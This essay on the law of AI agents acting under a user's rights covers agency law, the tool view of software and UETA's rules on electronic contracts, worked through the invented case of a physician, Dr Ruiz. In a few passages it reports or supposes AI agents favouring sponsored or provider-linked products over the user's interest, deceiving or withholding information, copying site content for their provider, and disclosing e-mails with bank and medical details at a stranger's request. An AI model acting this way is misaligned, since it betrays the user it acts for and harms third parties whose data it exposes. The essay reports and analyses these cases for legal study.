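# AI agents acting under a person's legal rights, licences and authorizations

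## What it means to act under another person's rights

An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that takes actions for a user and has some freedom over how it takes them. A chatbot can write the itinerary for a trip, while an agent can also book the trip and check the dates against the user's other plans (Raji and Bashir, 2026, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*). There is no agreed exact definition. Singapore's January 2026 framework for such systems notes this and instead describes common features, chiefly some independent planning and action over several steps towards a goal that the user defines.

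In law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act for someone else and under that person's control. The phrase "AI agent" does not imply this legal status. The principal is the person or company for whom, and under whose rights, the action is taken. The provider is the company that builds or runs the software.

Muse, a free assistant from Meta, brought AI agents to a wide public in 2026. That November, OpenAI unveiled a "Wallet" that connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets an agent pay within limits the user sets (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). The sums are still small. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Over the same period in 2025, Stripe processed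 $40 billion in payments of all kinds, 2,000 times as much.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) write in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that since late 2025, agents have been able to reach much of what their users can reach online, including pages behind a paywall or a password. An agent can operate a browser in which the user is already logged in, or it can use cookies (small files that keep a user logged in) that the user provides. Website operators struggle to tell the agent's visits from the user's own.

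A person can now give an AI agent technical access to nearly everything that runs on a password. Whether the agent's action has the legal effect she wanted, and whether she was free to act through an agent, depends on exactly which right, licence or authorization she held.

### Five kinds of entitlement

In everyday English, people call almost all of these things "rights". They speak of a right to paint their own bedroom, sell their car, practise medicine or read a newspaper they subscribe to, but these rights work quite differently when someone else tries to use them. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) separated the word's different meanings, and the encyclopedia entry *Rights* (2005) defines them plainly. The distinction between a liberty and a power matters most here.

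A person has a liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege, to do something if and only if she has no duty not to do it. For example, anyone may pick up a shell on a beach. A liberty alone gives its holder little protection. If two people are both free to take the same shell, whoever takes it first wrongs nobody.

A legal power is the ability to change one's own or another person's legal position. People exercise legal powers when they sell, promise, consent or abandon property. Before a car is sold, for example, the buyer has a duty to leave it alone. After the sale, the buyer may drive it away, and the seller has that duty instead. The sale has this effect because the law attaches it to certain words or gestures by certain people.

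People often have a liberty and a power together, which makes them easy to confuse, but either can exist without the other. Suppose a woman promises her brother that she will never sell the family piano, and then sells it. The sale is valid and the buyer owns the piano. She had the power to sell it but, as far as her brother is concerned, no liberty to do so. A houseguest with permission to play the piano has the liberty to play it but no power to sell it, so if he "sells" it to a neighbour, it still belongs to his host.

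This has practical consequences for software. Where a person merely has a liberty, the thing to find out is whether some rule forbids doing the act this way, and a mistake means that somebody has committed a wrong. Where she has a power, the thing to find out is whether a message from her software counts as her exercising it. A mistake there may mean that no contract ever came about. Or it may be the piano over again: an agent with instructions to spend at most $200 orders a $900 television, and the order binds the user although she had ruled it out. (Whether it really would bind her is a matter for contract law.)

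Hohfeld also used the term "immunity" for the ordinary protection against other people's powers. For example, a stranger cannot sell a woman's car or accept a job in her name. When she authorizes someone to act for her, she deliberately gives up part of that immunity. Most of the usefulness and most of the risk of delegation come from this.

An official licence or permit is the state's permission for a named, qualified holder to do what the law otherwise forbids. In Hohfeld's scheme the result is a liberty, and *Rights* gives licences to drive and to perform surgery as examples. A licence differs from other liberties because an authority has assessed one person, lifted a prohibition for that person on certain conditions, and can reimpose it. Some licences also confer powers. A physician's prescription, for example, changes what a pharmacist may lawfully dispense. In the United States, the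 states issue medical licences and permits to carry a handgun, so the conditions can differ between states.

A private permission also lifts a prohibition, but it comes from an owner. Someone who invites a neighbour in waives her claim that the neighbour stay out, and the neighbour gains a liberty to enter. An account on a shopping site works in much the same way, except that the company attaches written terms. Pattison and colleagues list typical terms that ban bots, automated access and sharing login details. A licensing board has to work within a statute, but they complain that a website owner has almost unlimited discretion to shut agents out.

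The remaining kind, a duty, is a burden. It is something a person must or must not do, often because somebody else has a claim to it. For example, an employer has a duty to pay wages, and her employee has a claim to them. Duties belong on the list because people also want help with duties such as paying bills and filing tax returns, and because using a power or a licence tends to bring duties with it. Handing over the work does not by itself transfer the duty, so an employer still owes wages if her payroll software fails.

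### Dr Ruiz hands over her credentials

An invented example helps distinguish the kinds. Dr Ruiz, a physician in the United States, has a small clinic, an account at an online shop, a brokerage account and a permit to carry a handgun. Short of time, she gives one AI agent all her credentials: the login for the clinic's prescribing system, her medical licence number, her passwords for the shop and the broker, a payment card, and a scan of the handgun permit. She tells it only to keep the clinic running and look after her money.

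| What she holds | Dr Ruiz's examples | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to act | Comparing the prices of examination gloves; reading published research | A legislature forbids the act, or she promises not to do it |
| Legal power | Ordering the gloves; telling her broker to sell shares | She gives up what the power is about, for instance by selling the shares |
| State licence or permit | Practising medicine; carrying a handgun | The authority suspends or revokes it, or it expires |
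| Private permission | Using the shop's website and the broker's trading system | The company closes the account under its terms |
| Duty | Paying for the gloves; treating patients with proper care | She performs it, or the person to whom she owes it releases her |

When the agent orders the gloves, that one click can involve most of the entries in the table. Dr Ruiz is free to buy gloves because no rule restricts them. The order, if it counts as hers, exercises her power to contract. It goes through an account that the shop lets her use on its terms, and once the contract exists, she owes the price. A problem with one of these doesn't necessarily affect the others. If the shop bans automated access, the agent's visit may breach the account's terms, but the contract may still be valid and Dr Ruiz may still owe the price.

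The medical licence and the handgun permit are harder to lend. The prescribing system may well accept a prescription from anyone with the login, but the state licensed Dr Ruiz after checking her training, and it has not checked the software. The scan of the handgun permit only lets the agent fill in a form that asks for the permit number, because the person is still the one who carries the gun.

In each of these cases the agent has received a practical ability. A password works whether or not a legal liberty or power supports its use, so a system's acceptance of what the agent does is poor evidence that Dr Ruiz could lawfully do it that way.

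### Four questions

Whether she can use a given entitlement through her agent, and what follows if she does, comes down to this:

1. May she act through someone else at all?
2. If so, may that someone be software?
3. Whose act is it in law?
4. Who answers for any harm?

People can exercise most legal powers through someone else, as they do every day when they send others to shop, sign and sell for them. But a voter in an American public election cannot send a friend to the polling station to vote in her place, however exact her instructions. A contract can also rule this out, as when the usual terms of a gym membership don't allow a member to send her sister instead.

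Software may not be allowed to act for a person even where another human could. A statute may require a person with a certain qualification, and a website may tolerate a spouse who shares the login but ban all bots. Pattison and colleagues argue for a strong presumption in the software's favour, at least for access to online services. They reason that a delegate needs no entitlement of its own because it is only a means for the principal to use hers. They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot, since blocking the surrogate would also block the patient. They also compare it to a browser, arguing that a website should not make access depend on which browser a subscriber uses or, by the same reasoning, on whether she uses an agent.

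These comparisons lead to different conclusions. If the agent is like a browser, only the user is acting, so the question of acting through someone else doesn't arise. If the agent is like a surrogate, there is a second actor, and someone has to decide who qualifies as one.

Companies may stop customers from lending their access to other people, as with the gym member's sister, and the paper considers why they shouldn't also be allowed to stop customers from lending it to software. It argues that a human borrower gets something she would otherwise have paid for, whereas an AI agent draws no private benefit from the content and was never going to be a customer. That seems right about the software but less clearly right about its provider. Landymore notes that Meta hopes to cover the cost of running Muse with fees on the purchases its agents make, so Meta would profit from the visit too.

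The reply also does not apply to licences, because a state that requires a surgeon to operate personally is not worried about lost sales. Pattison and colleagues accept that websites may restrict agents to prevent the unauthorized practice of regulated professions, insider trading, or anything else that would be unlawful if the principal did it. Their proposal is about what the law should allow, and it is much stronger for the shop account than for the rest of what Dr Ruiz handed over.

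In law, attribution is the rule that decides whose act something is. An AI agent's act might be attributed to the user, the provider or possibly nobody. The answer matters even when nothing goes wrong, because a contract needs parties and a prescription needs a prescriber. The user is usually the obvious candidate, but not always. Suppose that Dr Ruiz's agent, while comparing gloves, also copies the shop's pages as training data for its provider. Pattison and colleagues treat this kind of conduct as a violation of the relationship between principal and agent, and it would be odd to call it Dr Ruiz's act merely because the agent used her account.

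The person who pays for harm need not be the person whose act caused it. Employers, for example, often pay for harm caused by their employees' carelessness. Disputes over who should pay for AI agents' mistakes will be common, at least for a while. In autumn 2026 Visa sent 22 agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, fifteen trips each. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, and that many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask a necessary question, such as whether the television had to work with video games.

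If the agent orders the wrong television, Dr Ruiz can send it back, and she, the shop and the provider can dispute who pays the postage. If the agent issues a wrong prescription, the patient will want compensation, and the state may also want to suspend somebody's licence. The agent has no money or licence of its own, so the patient and the state will look for a person or company behind it.

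## Whether software can be an agent in law

If Dr Ruiz sent a human assistant to buy the gloves, lawyers would use agency law to decide whose purchase it was and who would pay for the assistant's mistakes. Most lawyers who have looked at whether the same rules cover her software think a program does not qualify as an agent.

### What makes someone an agent

American agency law comes mostly from court decisions, and its details vary between states. The usual starting point is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of those decisions. Courts and legislatures give it a lot of weight, although it is not a statute. Its definition of agency requires that the principal "manifests assent", in words or by conduct, to the agent acting for her and under her control, and that the agent agrees to do so.

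The requirement of control excludes many ordinary business relationships. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* gives the example of *Batzel v. Smith* (2003). A company had paid a website operator $8,000 in sponsorship. When the operator posted a message accusing a woman of owning looted paintings, she sued both him and the company. The judges agreed that the company was not the operator's principal, even though it hoped to benefit from the site, because it had no right to control what he published.

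One basis for an agent's power to bind the principal, for instance to a contract, is actual authority. An agent has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct towards her that the principal wants her to act that way.

Instructions rarely cover everything, so actual authority includes whatever they reasonably imply. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. They think the assistant probably had authority to choose the most expensive option, since the job was urgent and the boss had not mentioned price.

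The power can also rest on apparent authority, which comes from what the principal led a third party to reasonably believe. An agent can therefore bind her principal while disobeying orders. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), which DeMott also discusses, a record company hired singers for recitals that compared their live voices with its recordings. The company had told its hiring agent to make the singers' pay depend on the revenue from each recital. The agent instead promised them unconditional fees, as was standard in the music business. The company was liable for the fees because the singers had no reason to suspect that it had limited the agent's authority.

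If the agent had neither kind of authority, the principal can still approve the act afterwards. Lawyers call this ratification.

In return for this power, agents owe duties to their principals. The American Law Institute lists a general duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. An agent must not use the position to gain a material benefit from a third party, or use the principal's confidential information for her own purposes. She must also stay within her actual authority and follow lawful instructions. The Edison company's hiring agent bound the company and broke this last duty in the same conversation.

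### Why a program fails the definition

Almost any person can be an agent. Even a child can bind an adult to a contract that the child could not make on her own account, provided that she understands enough to agree to the role and carry it out. The difficulty for software is the word "person". Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, sets out the four kinds that the Restatement recognizes:

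- individual human beings
- organizations that can hold rights and incur obligations
- governmental bodies
- any other entity that can hold rights and incur obligations

A company can be an agent in law because it can own property, owe money and go to court, none of which a program can do. The Restatement's official commentary, quoted in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026), describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt calls this the apparent consensus, though some scholars dissent.

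Software lacks other elements of agency besides personhood. Desai and Riedl point out that it never consents to anything; someone builds it, and someone, often a different person, puts it to work. Actual authority also depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and researchers disagree about whether, and in what sense, an AI agent has beliefs.

Seng and Tan (2021) raise another problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*. A human agent who deals with a third party implicitly promises that she has the authority she claims, and the third party can sue her if she lacks it. It is hard to see how a program could make that promise or pay damages for breaking it. The third party could sue the program's owner instead, but an owner who is also the user would then be both agent and principal.

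Powell nevertheless wants the law to recognize some software as a person. The same official commentary describes programs as instrumentalities "at present", which leaves room for a different rule later. Powell argues that its drafters were thinking of automated programs, which follow a fixed routine in a predictable setting, rather than autonomous systems that can handle the unexpected. As a fallback, Powell discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, in which someone sets up a limited liability company, arranges for it to have no human members, and leaves a program in control. The company is a legal person, so it could be an agent. State legislatures could prevent this by amending their company statutes.

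Legal personhood has never tracked capability very closely, so AI agents have not become legal persons merely by becoming far more capable since 2006. The law treats a shell company with no staff as a person, for example, but not an intelligent animal such as a dog. However good a program gets at shopping, it will not be able to own money or be sued unless a legislature or a court changes its status.

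### The program as a tool

If the program isn't an agent, what is it? DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter (the scholar in charge of drafting it), answers that it is a tool. The argument goes like this:

1. Only a person, meaning something that can hold rights and owe duties, can be a principal or an agent.
2. A computer program is not a person.
3. So a program that makes a transaction is an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.
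4. If the program malfunctions, the user is in the same position under agency law as someone whose fax machine malfunctions. This is so even if neither the user nor the designer foresaw the fault.
5. So the user cannot escape by arguing that the program went off on its own.

The last step removes a defence for employers, who are usually liable for their employees' carelessness but not for harm caused on what lawyers call a "frolic". For example, if a delivery driver abandons his round to visit a friend and hits a cyclist on the way, the employer may not be liable, because the driver was pursuing his own ends. DeMott holds that a malfunctioning program is nothing like this driver. American statutes on electronic contracting also treat such programs as tools.

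The argument depends most on step 3, which doesn't follow from the first two steps alone. A program that is not an agent might also be nobody's instrument, and what it did might be nobody's act. Seng and Tan defend the step with an illustration from the Restatement. A man trains his dog to fetch beer from the local shop, and he pays the shop later. One day the dog goes without being sent. The man still owes for the beer, although the dog is not his agent, because he has bought it himself by means of the dog. Courts have long reasoned this way about machines. In 1933, for example, a US court held that a coin-operated gas meter could make a sale with no human involved.

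A modern AI agent is much less predictable than a gas meter. Seng and Tan reply that even its surprising behaviour stays within limits that people set. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators took for a mistake but that turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. The move was unexpected, but the program was still doing what its designers had built it to do, which was to win.

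Seng and Tan wrote in 2021 that existing systems could not take on an arbitrarily wide variety of tasks. This part of their case is out of date, because AI agents now carry out open-ended projects of many kinds. Kolt considers the typewriter comparison out of date too, because AI agents can deceive people and strategically withhold information. Seng and Tan also argue that even a conscious machine could not be a legal agent until the law made it a person. That argument does not depend on the state of technology, and it still seems right.

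The tool view leaves users some protection. It treats an order placed through software as the user's own act, but she keeps the ordinary defences of contract law. In *Chwee Kin Keong v. Digilandmall.com*, a Singapore case cited by Seng and Tan, a shop's website automatically confirmed orders for laser printers at prices that were far too low. The court held that the confirmations had formed contracts, but released the shop from them because of the mistake. If software injures a stranger, Seng and Tan would ask whether the user was careless in choosing, testing, operating or monitoring it. A user who took reasonable care might owe nothing.

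### Borrowing from agency law

Kolt agrees that agency law does not directly apply to software but finds it useful enough to draw on anyway. Kolt describes AI agents as "not mere tools, but actors". Suppose a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify which website the agent should use, what it may sell or how hard it may push customers.

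Agency law has dealt for centuries with how agents interpret instructions, a problem that does not arise with a tool such as a typewriter. A human agent has to work out reasonably what the principal wants, and sometimes has to go back and ask. The duty of loyalty covers much of what the instructions leave out. An agent may generally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent, or in an emergency when the agent cannot reach the principal. A similar rule would be useful for AI agents, since some of them create further agents to do part of a job.

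Desai and Riedl borrow from agency law more cautiously, treating it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to software engineering for ways to meet them. Human agents behave partly because they fear lawsuits, lost pay and prison, but these threats don't deter a program. However, an AI agent can buy only through the interface a seller provides, and that interface can refuse an order that breaks the rules. Software could also require the seller to check an AI agent's limits before dealing with it. Agency law doesn't require this and relies largely on human agents to behave.

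One objection to treating software as a legal person is that companies could then blame it for their own failings. After its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

The analogy seems valuable as a guide for designers, but as a rule for courts it has an awkward consequence, which the legal scholar Simon Chesterman describes in a passage that Kolt quotes. A principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond the agent's actual and apparent authority. The further an AI agent strays from its instructions, then, the better the user's excuse becomes, whereas under the tool view straying is no excuse.

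Cheong, Hua and colleagues also object to the analogy in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, because agency law assumes that one principal controls one agent, but several parties control an AI agent. One company trains the model, another may run it on its servers, and a third may build the app and write standing instructions that the user never sees. The user then adds their own request.

Two studies give evidence that parties other than the person an AI agent acts for can influence what it does. Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as shopping advisers and found that most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Shapira and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents that disclosed 124 e-mails, some containing bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner made an urgent-sounding request.

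Agency law has never required a principal to control how the agent thinks. A client does not choose what her lawyer learned at law school, but she can instruct the lawyer and dismiss him, and the user of an AI agent can do much the same. However, an AI provider's hidden instructions can affect every task, whereas a law school does not instruct its graduates while they work for clients. The provider's influence therefore seems a stronger objection to expecting loyalty from an AI agent than to asking what authority the user gave it. It also counts against treating the agent as a tool, because the maker of a typewriter has no say in what its owner types.

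### An order for $50,000

Suppose Dr Ruiz tells her AI agent to spend up to $5,000 on gloves, and it orders $50,000 worth from a supplier that doesn't know about the limit.

Under the tool view, the order is hers, as if she had typed an extra zero. She owes $50,000 unless she has a defence such as mistake.

Agency law can be applied by analogy, as if a human assistant had placed the order. The assistant would have had no actual authority, because nobody who had heard the instruction could reasonably believe that Dr Ruiz wanted to spend $50,000. The supplier would have to show apparent authority, which must be based on something Dr Ruiz herself said or did.

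A federal court in Massachusetts decided *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* in 2006. Albert Arillotta had e-mailed the railway company CSX to say that he wanted to buy old railcars for scrap, and introduced himself as being "from interstate demolition and recovery express", two businesses that shared an office. CSX handed over the railcars, and he dismantled them and took them away. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. Interstate Demolition no longer existed by then, so CSX sued Recovery Express.

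Arillotta had no formal position at Recovery Express, but the company had given him an e-mail address with its domain name. CSX could point to nothing else the company had done, because everything else CSX had heard about the connection came from Arillotta. DeMott explains that the address showed some association between Arillotta and the company, but not what he was allowed to do. The court observed that if an address were enough, every employee who had one, "down to the night watchman", could make the same contracts as the president. It compared the address to a business card or headed notepaper and ruled against CSX.

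If Dr Ruiz's AI agent merely writes to the supplier from her clinic's e-mail address, the supplier is in much the same position as CSX. Adding that the agent has permission to spend $50,000 makes no difference, because that statement comes from the agent and not from her.

A purchasing account is better evidence, because Dr Ruiz opened it with this supplier to buy things. By connecting the agent to it, she has arguably put the agent in a position like that of Edison's hiring agent, whose private limits outsiders could not see. The supplier's case is stronger still if she has paid for similar orders before. But if she normally spends $3,000, a sensible supplier might telephone her first.

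In an apparent authority case, the supplier believes that it is dealing with somebody's agent. Here, unlike in the railcar case, the software may log in as Dr Ruiz, and the supplier will then think that it is dealing with Dr Ruiz herself. The closest rule in the Restatement may be estoppel. A person who carelessly leads others to believe that a transaction is on her account can be liable to someone who justifiably relies on this and loses by it. A supplier that had already shipped the gloves might succeed on this basis. One that had only confirmed the order would find it harder, because it had not yet lost anything.

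The table shows how the approaches would probably come out, leaving aside any defence of mistake.

| Facts | Tool view | Agency law by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ordered from the clinic's e-mail address, and the supplier had never dealt with her | She owes $50,000 | She owes nothing, as in the CSX case |
| The agent used an account through which she had paid for similar orders | She owes $50,000 | She owes $50,000, through apparent authority |
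| The supplier could see her $5,000 limit | She probably owes nothing, since the supplier knew that she did not want this order | She owes nothing |
| She learned of the order and chose to keep all the gloves | She owes $50,000 | She owes $50,000, through ratification |

The approaches disagree only about the supplier that had never dealt with Dr Ruiz. Under agency law, this supplier could sue a human assistant who had wrongly claimed authority. Principals have a similar claim against the agent when they have to honour an unauthorized deal. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes an agent who may spend $100 but spends $150, and so owes the $50 difference. An AI agent has no money to pay anyone. If courts applied the rules on authority to software, the new supplier would bear the loss, although Dr Ruiz chose the software and could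 have set a limit on the payment card.

This is a good reason to prefer the tool view for dealings with outsiders. Another is that principals who regret a deal sometimes falsely deny authorizing it, as DeMott notes. Under the tool view, a supplier does not have to find out what a customer privately told her software.

Dr Ruiz may still feel that the provider should pay. The legal scholars Samir Chopra and Laurence White distinguish errors in the user's specifications from malfunctions, where the software fails to follow them. They object that the tool view leaves the user primarily liable for both. Seng and Tan respond with the example of eBay, which built and runs the software that the buyer, the seller and the marketplace each act through. They argue that eBay should bear the loss if that software malfunctions.

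That answer works because one company runs everything. Dr Ruiz's supplier is independent of the company that provides her agent. The supplier can hold her to the order and leave her to recover the money from the provider, whose terms of service will probably include a warning that the software may make mistakes.

### The provider as legal agent

Unlike its software, the provider is a legal person, and usually one with money. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, suggest that the customer could be the principal and the provider her legal agent. A court would look at factors including how the customer set up the software and what terms she accepted. They report that some providers' terms already declare an agency relationship. Other providers may prefer to call themselves independent contractors, but Stern and Greenwood advise this only if customers use the product in a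 way that fits that description.

The provider could be the agent even if the software is only a tool. DeMott argues that a program is the instrument of "the person who uses it", and a provider that runs an AI agent on its own servers is arguably using it too. The software would then be the provider's tool, and the provider would be Dr Ruiz's agent. If the $50,000 order bound her, the provider would have exceeded its actual authority and would owe her for the loss, which, unlike the software, it could pay.

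Treating the provider as the user's legal agent would also create a duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for under $500. Her AI agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys the more expensive one because its provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would be disloyal, and so would the provider if it were her legal agent. Meta's plan to fund Muse with fees on purchases might also conflict with this duty if the shops pay the fees.

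Users can consent to such arrangements, but the American Law Institute requires the agent to act in good faith and disclose the material facts. The consent must also cover a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. A vague sentence in the terms of service might not be enough.

The main obstacle is that agency requires the provider to have agreed to act under the customer's control. A company that sells the same service to millions of people on its own terms may not have agreed to that. Cheong and colleagues argue that none of the companies behind an AI agent fits the role of legal agent by itself, and that the user has no contract with most of them. Providers also build in safety rules that users cannot switch off. Legal agents may refuse unlawful instructions too, but a provider's rules can also block lawful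 ones.

The argument is therefore strongest against a company that trains the model, runs the shopping agent and promises customers that it will find them the best deal. It is weak against a company that only published a model, which someone else built into an app.

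## Contracts made by software

Under the tool view, when Dr Ruiz's software places an order, the order is hers. But a contract needs agreement, and it is not obvious how she agreed to something she never saw. American legislatures dealt with this problem around 2000, with online shops and automatic stock systems in mind.

### A contract that nobody read

The main state law is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts statutes for states to adopt. Judges often consult the Conference's official comments explaining its statutes, though the comments are not law. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted UETA. The wording varies little between states. For example, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission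 of electronic record* closely follows UETA's section on errors. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers many of the same issues nationwide.

UETA leaves ordinary contract law unchanged. It mainly stops people from escaping a contract on the ground that it was made electronically. It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and a court can infer that agreement from their conduct.

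Suppose that Dr Ruiz's clinic uses about 100 boxes of gloves a month and that her AI agent watches the stock. One Sunday night it orders 100 boxes at $8 each from a supplier's website, which accepts automatically while everyone is asleep. UETA leads to a contract in these steps:

1. Her AI agent and the supplier's website are both "electronic agents", the statutory name for a program that starts or answers transactions without review by an individual (section 2(6)). The name does not make either of them a legal agent.
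2. Electronic agents can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did (section 14(1)).
3. The intention that contract law requires comes from the programming and use of the machines, according to the official comments.
4. The order is attributable to Dr Ruiz if it was her act (section 9(a)). The comments count the actions of her electronic agent as hers.
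5. Ordinary contract law determines the terms (section 14(3)), so she owes $800.

The drafters illustrate the fourth step with a computer programmed to order goods when stock information falls within certain parameters. They treat its order like one an employee sends "pursuant to authority". Neither example covers an order outside the parameters or the employee's authority.

If the AI agent shows Dr Ruiz the order and she approves it, she has bought gloves online. If she only approved general instructions a week earlier, the software would still meet E-SIGN's definition of an electronic agent, because the definition, which OpenJurist reproduces, refers to review "at the time of the action or response".

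Under section 101(h) of E-SIGN, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it. This applies only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents for the web, points out that the statute never defines this condition. Section 9 of UETA adds little guidance, because its drafters meant to keep the existing rules on attribution. The statutes therefore establish that machines can make valid contracts, but older law mostly governs disputes about whom those contracts bind.

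According to one comment on section 9, a record belongs to "the person operating or programing the machine", not to the machine. In 1999 one company often did both. Today a provider programs the AI agent and Dr Ruiz operates it, and the comment does not specify which of them the record belongs to. Dr Ruiz still seems the better candidate, since the order is in her name and she receives the gloves.

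### When 100 boxes become 1,000

Stern and Greenwood give the example of a shopping bot that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. Section 10 of UETA deals with errors, and its drafters also used a misplaced zero as their example. An extra zero in Dr Ruiz's order means 1,000 boxes and a bill for $8,000.

Section 10(2) protects people who make mistakes on somebody else's website. Suppose Dr Ruiz, buying in her own name, orders gloves on the supplier's site herself and types 1,000 instead of 100. She can cancel if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She has to tell the supplier promptly that she made an error and did not intend to be bound, and take reasonable steps to return the gloves. She must also not have benefited from them, for example by using some on patients.

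A shop cannot remove this right with an "all sales final" clause. But it can add a confirmation screen, which the drafters wanted to encourage. If Dr Ruiz approves the wrong quantity on that screen, she can no longer rely on section 10(2).

Section 10(1) covers parties who have agreed on a procedure for catching errors. Suppose a buyer and her supplier have agreed that the supplier will text her a code to confirm any order above 300 boxes. Her AI agent orders 1,000 by mistake, and the supplier ships them without sending the code. If she has followed the procedure herself, she can cancel. The drafters meant this rule to cover machine errors as well as human ones, so it can help someone who uses an AI agent, but she has to agree on the procedure with the supplier in advance.

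Section 10(3) leaves everything else to other law, including the law of mistake, and to the parties' contract.

Suppose Dr Ruiz asks her own AI agent for 100 boxes and it orders 1,000. On a broad reading of section 10(2) of UETA, she can cancel if nobody gave her an opportunity to stop the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* (2026) adopts this reading. It recommends confirmation prompts and limits on purchase size, and warns providers that they cannot avoid the rule by making the customer solely liable in their terms.

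On a narrow reading, she cannot, because section 10(2) applies to an error "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", and here the error was made by her own software. The comments add that an electronic agent's mistake is a "system error", which falls under section 10(1) or the law of mistake. The narrow reading fits both the text and the comments much better.

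The broad reading is stronger if Dr Ruiz made the mistake herself, for example by telling her AI agent to buy 1,000 boxes when she meant 100, and the agent did as she asked. If the AI agent is only her tool, she was dealing with the supplier's website through it, much as she would through a browser, and that website is another person's electronic agent. The supplier may reply that its site displayed a confirmation screen. But Dr Ruiz never saw the screen because her AI agent clicked through it, and it is unclear under section 10 whether that counts as giving her an opportunity to prevent or correct the error.

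Who provides the assistant also matters. If she makes a mistake while talking to the supplier's own shopping assistant, section 10(2) clearly covers her. If an independent company provides the assistant, she could argue that it is that company's electronic agent. But under the section she would then have to notify that company and return the gloves to it, even though the supplier is demanding the $8,000.

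| What happened | Where UETA sends the dispute | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Ruiz typed 1,000 on the supplier's site, which had no confirmation step | Section 10(2) | She can cancel if she acts promptly and returns the gloves unused |
| She typed 1,000 and then approved it on a confirmation screen | Law of mistake | She probably owes $8,000 |
| She mistakenly told her own AI agent to buy 1,000 | Arguably section 10(2), otherwise the law of mistake | Uncertain |
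| She asked her AI agent for 100 and it ordered 1,000 | Law of mistake; section 10(2) on the broad reading | She probably owes $8,000 unless the supplier had reason to suspect an error |
| Her AI agent ordered 1,000 and the supplier skipped an agreed check | Section 10(1) | She can cancel |

The drafters wanted to give people who use electronic agents a reason to build in safeguards. When an independent provider's software makes a mistake, the broad reading puts the loss on a supplier that did not choose the software and cannot change it. That seems a poor way to improve the software, although the supplier could add checks of its own.

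The American law of mistake makes it harder to escape a contract than section 10(2) does. UETA's comments refer to the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, another American Law Institute summary. Under the Restatement, a party can escape a contract because of her own mistake only if she was wrong about a basic assumption, the mistake seriously harms her, and she does not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other side must have known of, had reason to know of or caused the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

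A supplier that has sold Dr Ruiz 100 boxes every month for two years arguably has reason to suspect an order for 1,000, but a new supplier doesn't, since 1,000 boxes is a plausible bulk order. Dr Ruiz may bear the risk if she knew that her AI agent sometimes misread quantities and still let it order unsupervised.

### Whose knowledge counts

It is harder to establish what a supplier knew when the supplier also used software to make the deal. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a dispute about cryptocurrency trades.

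B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to trade on an exchange run by Quoine. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut off the market data that Quoine's own program needed to place orders, and the exchange ran short of orders. The exchange then automatically closed the positions of some customers who were trading with borrowed money, buying ether for them at the best price available.

B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for the program to use when it lacked data. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times their market value. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

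Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 knew or should have known about it. The majority observed that the programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and had no knowledge of their own. It therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and intended when he wrote the program, and at anything he learned before the trades. He had not chosen the price to exploit other people's errors, so the defence of mistake failed. The majority also thought that the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades.

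Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

These tests could give different results for Dr Ruiz. The supplier's programmer presumably wrote the website to accept orders, without any plan to profit from misplaced zeros. If so, under the majority's approach the supplier knew of no mistake, however strange the order. Under Mance's approach, the supplier would find it hard to defend a small clinic's order for 100,000 boxes, about 83 years' supply.

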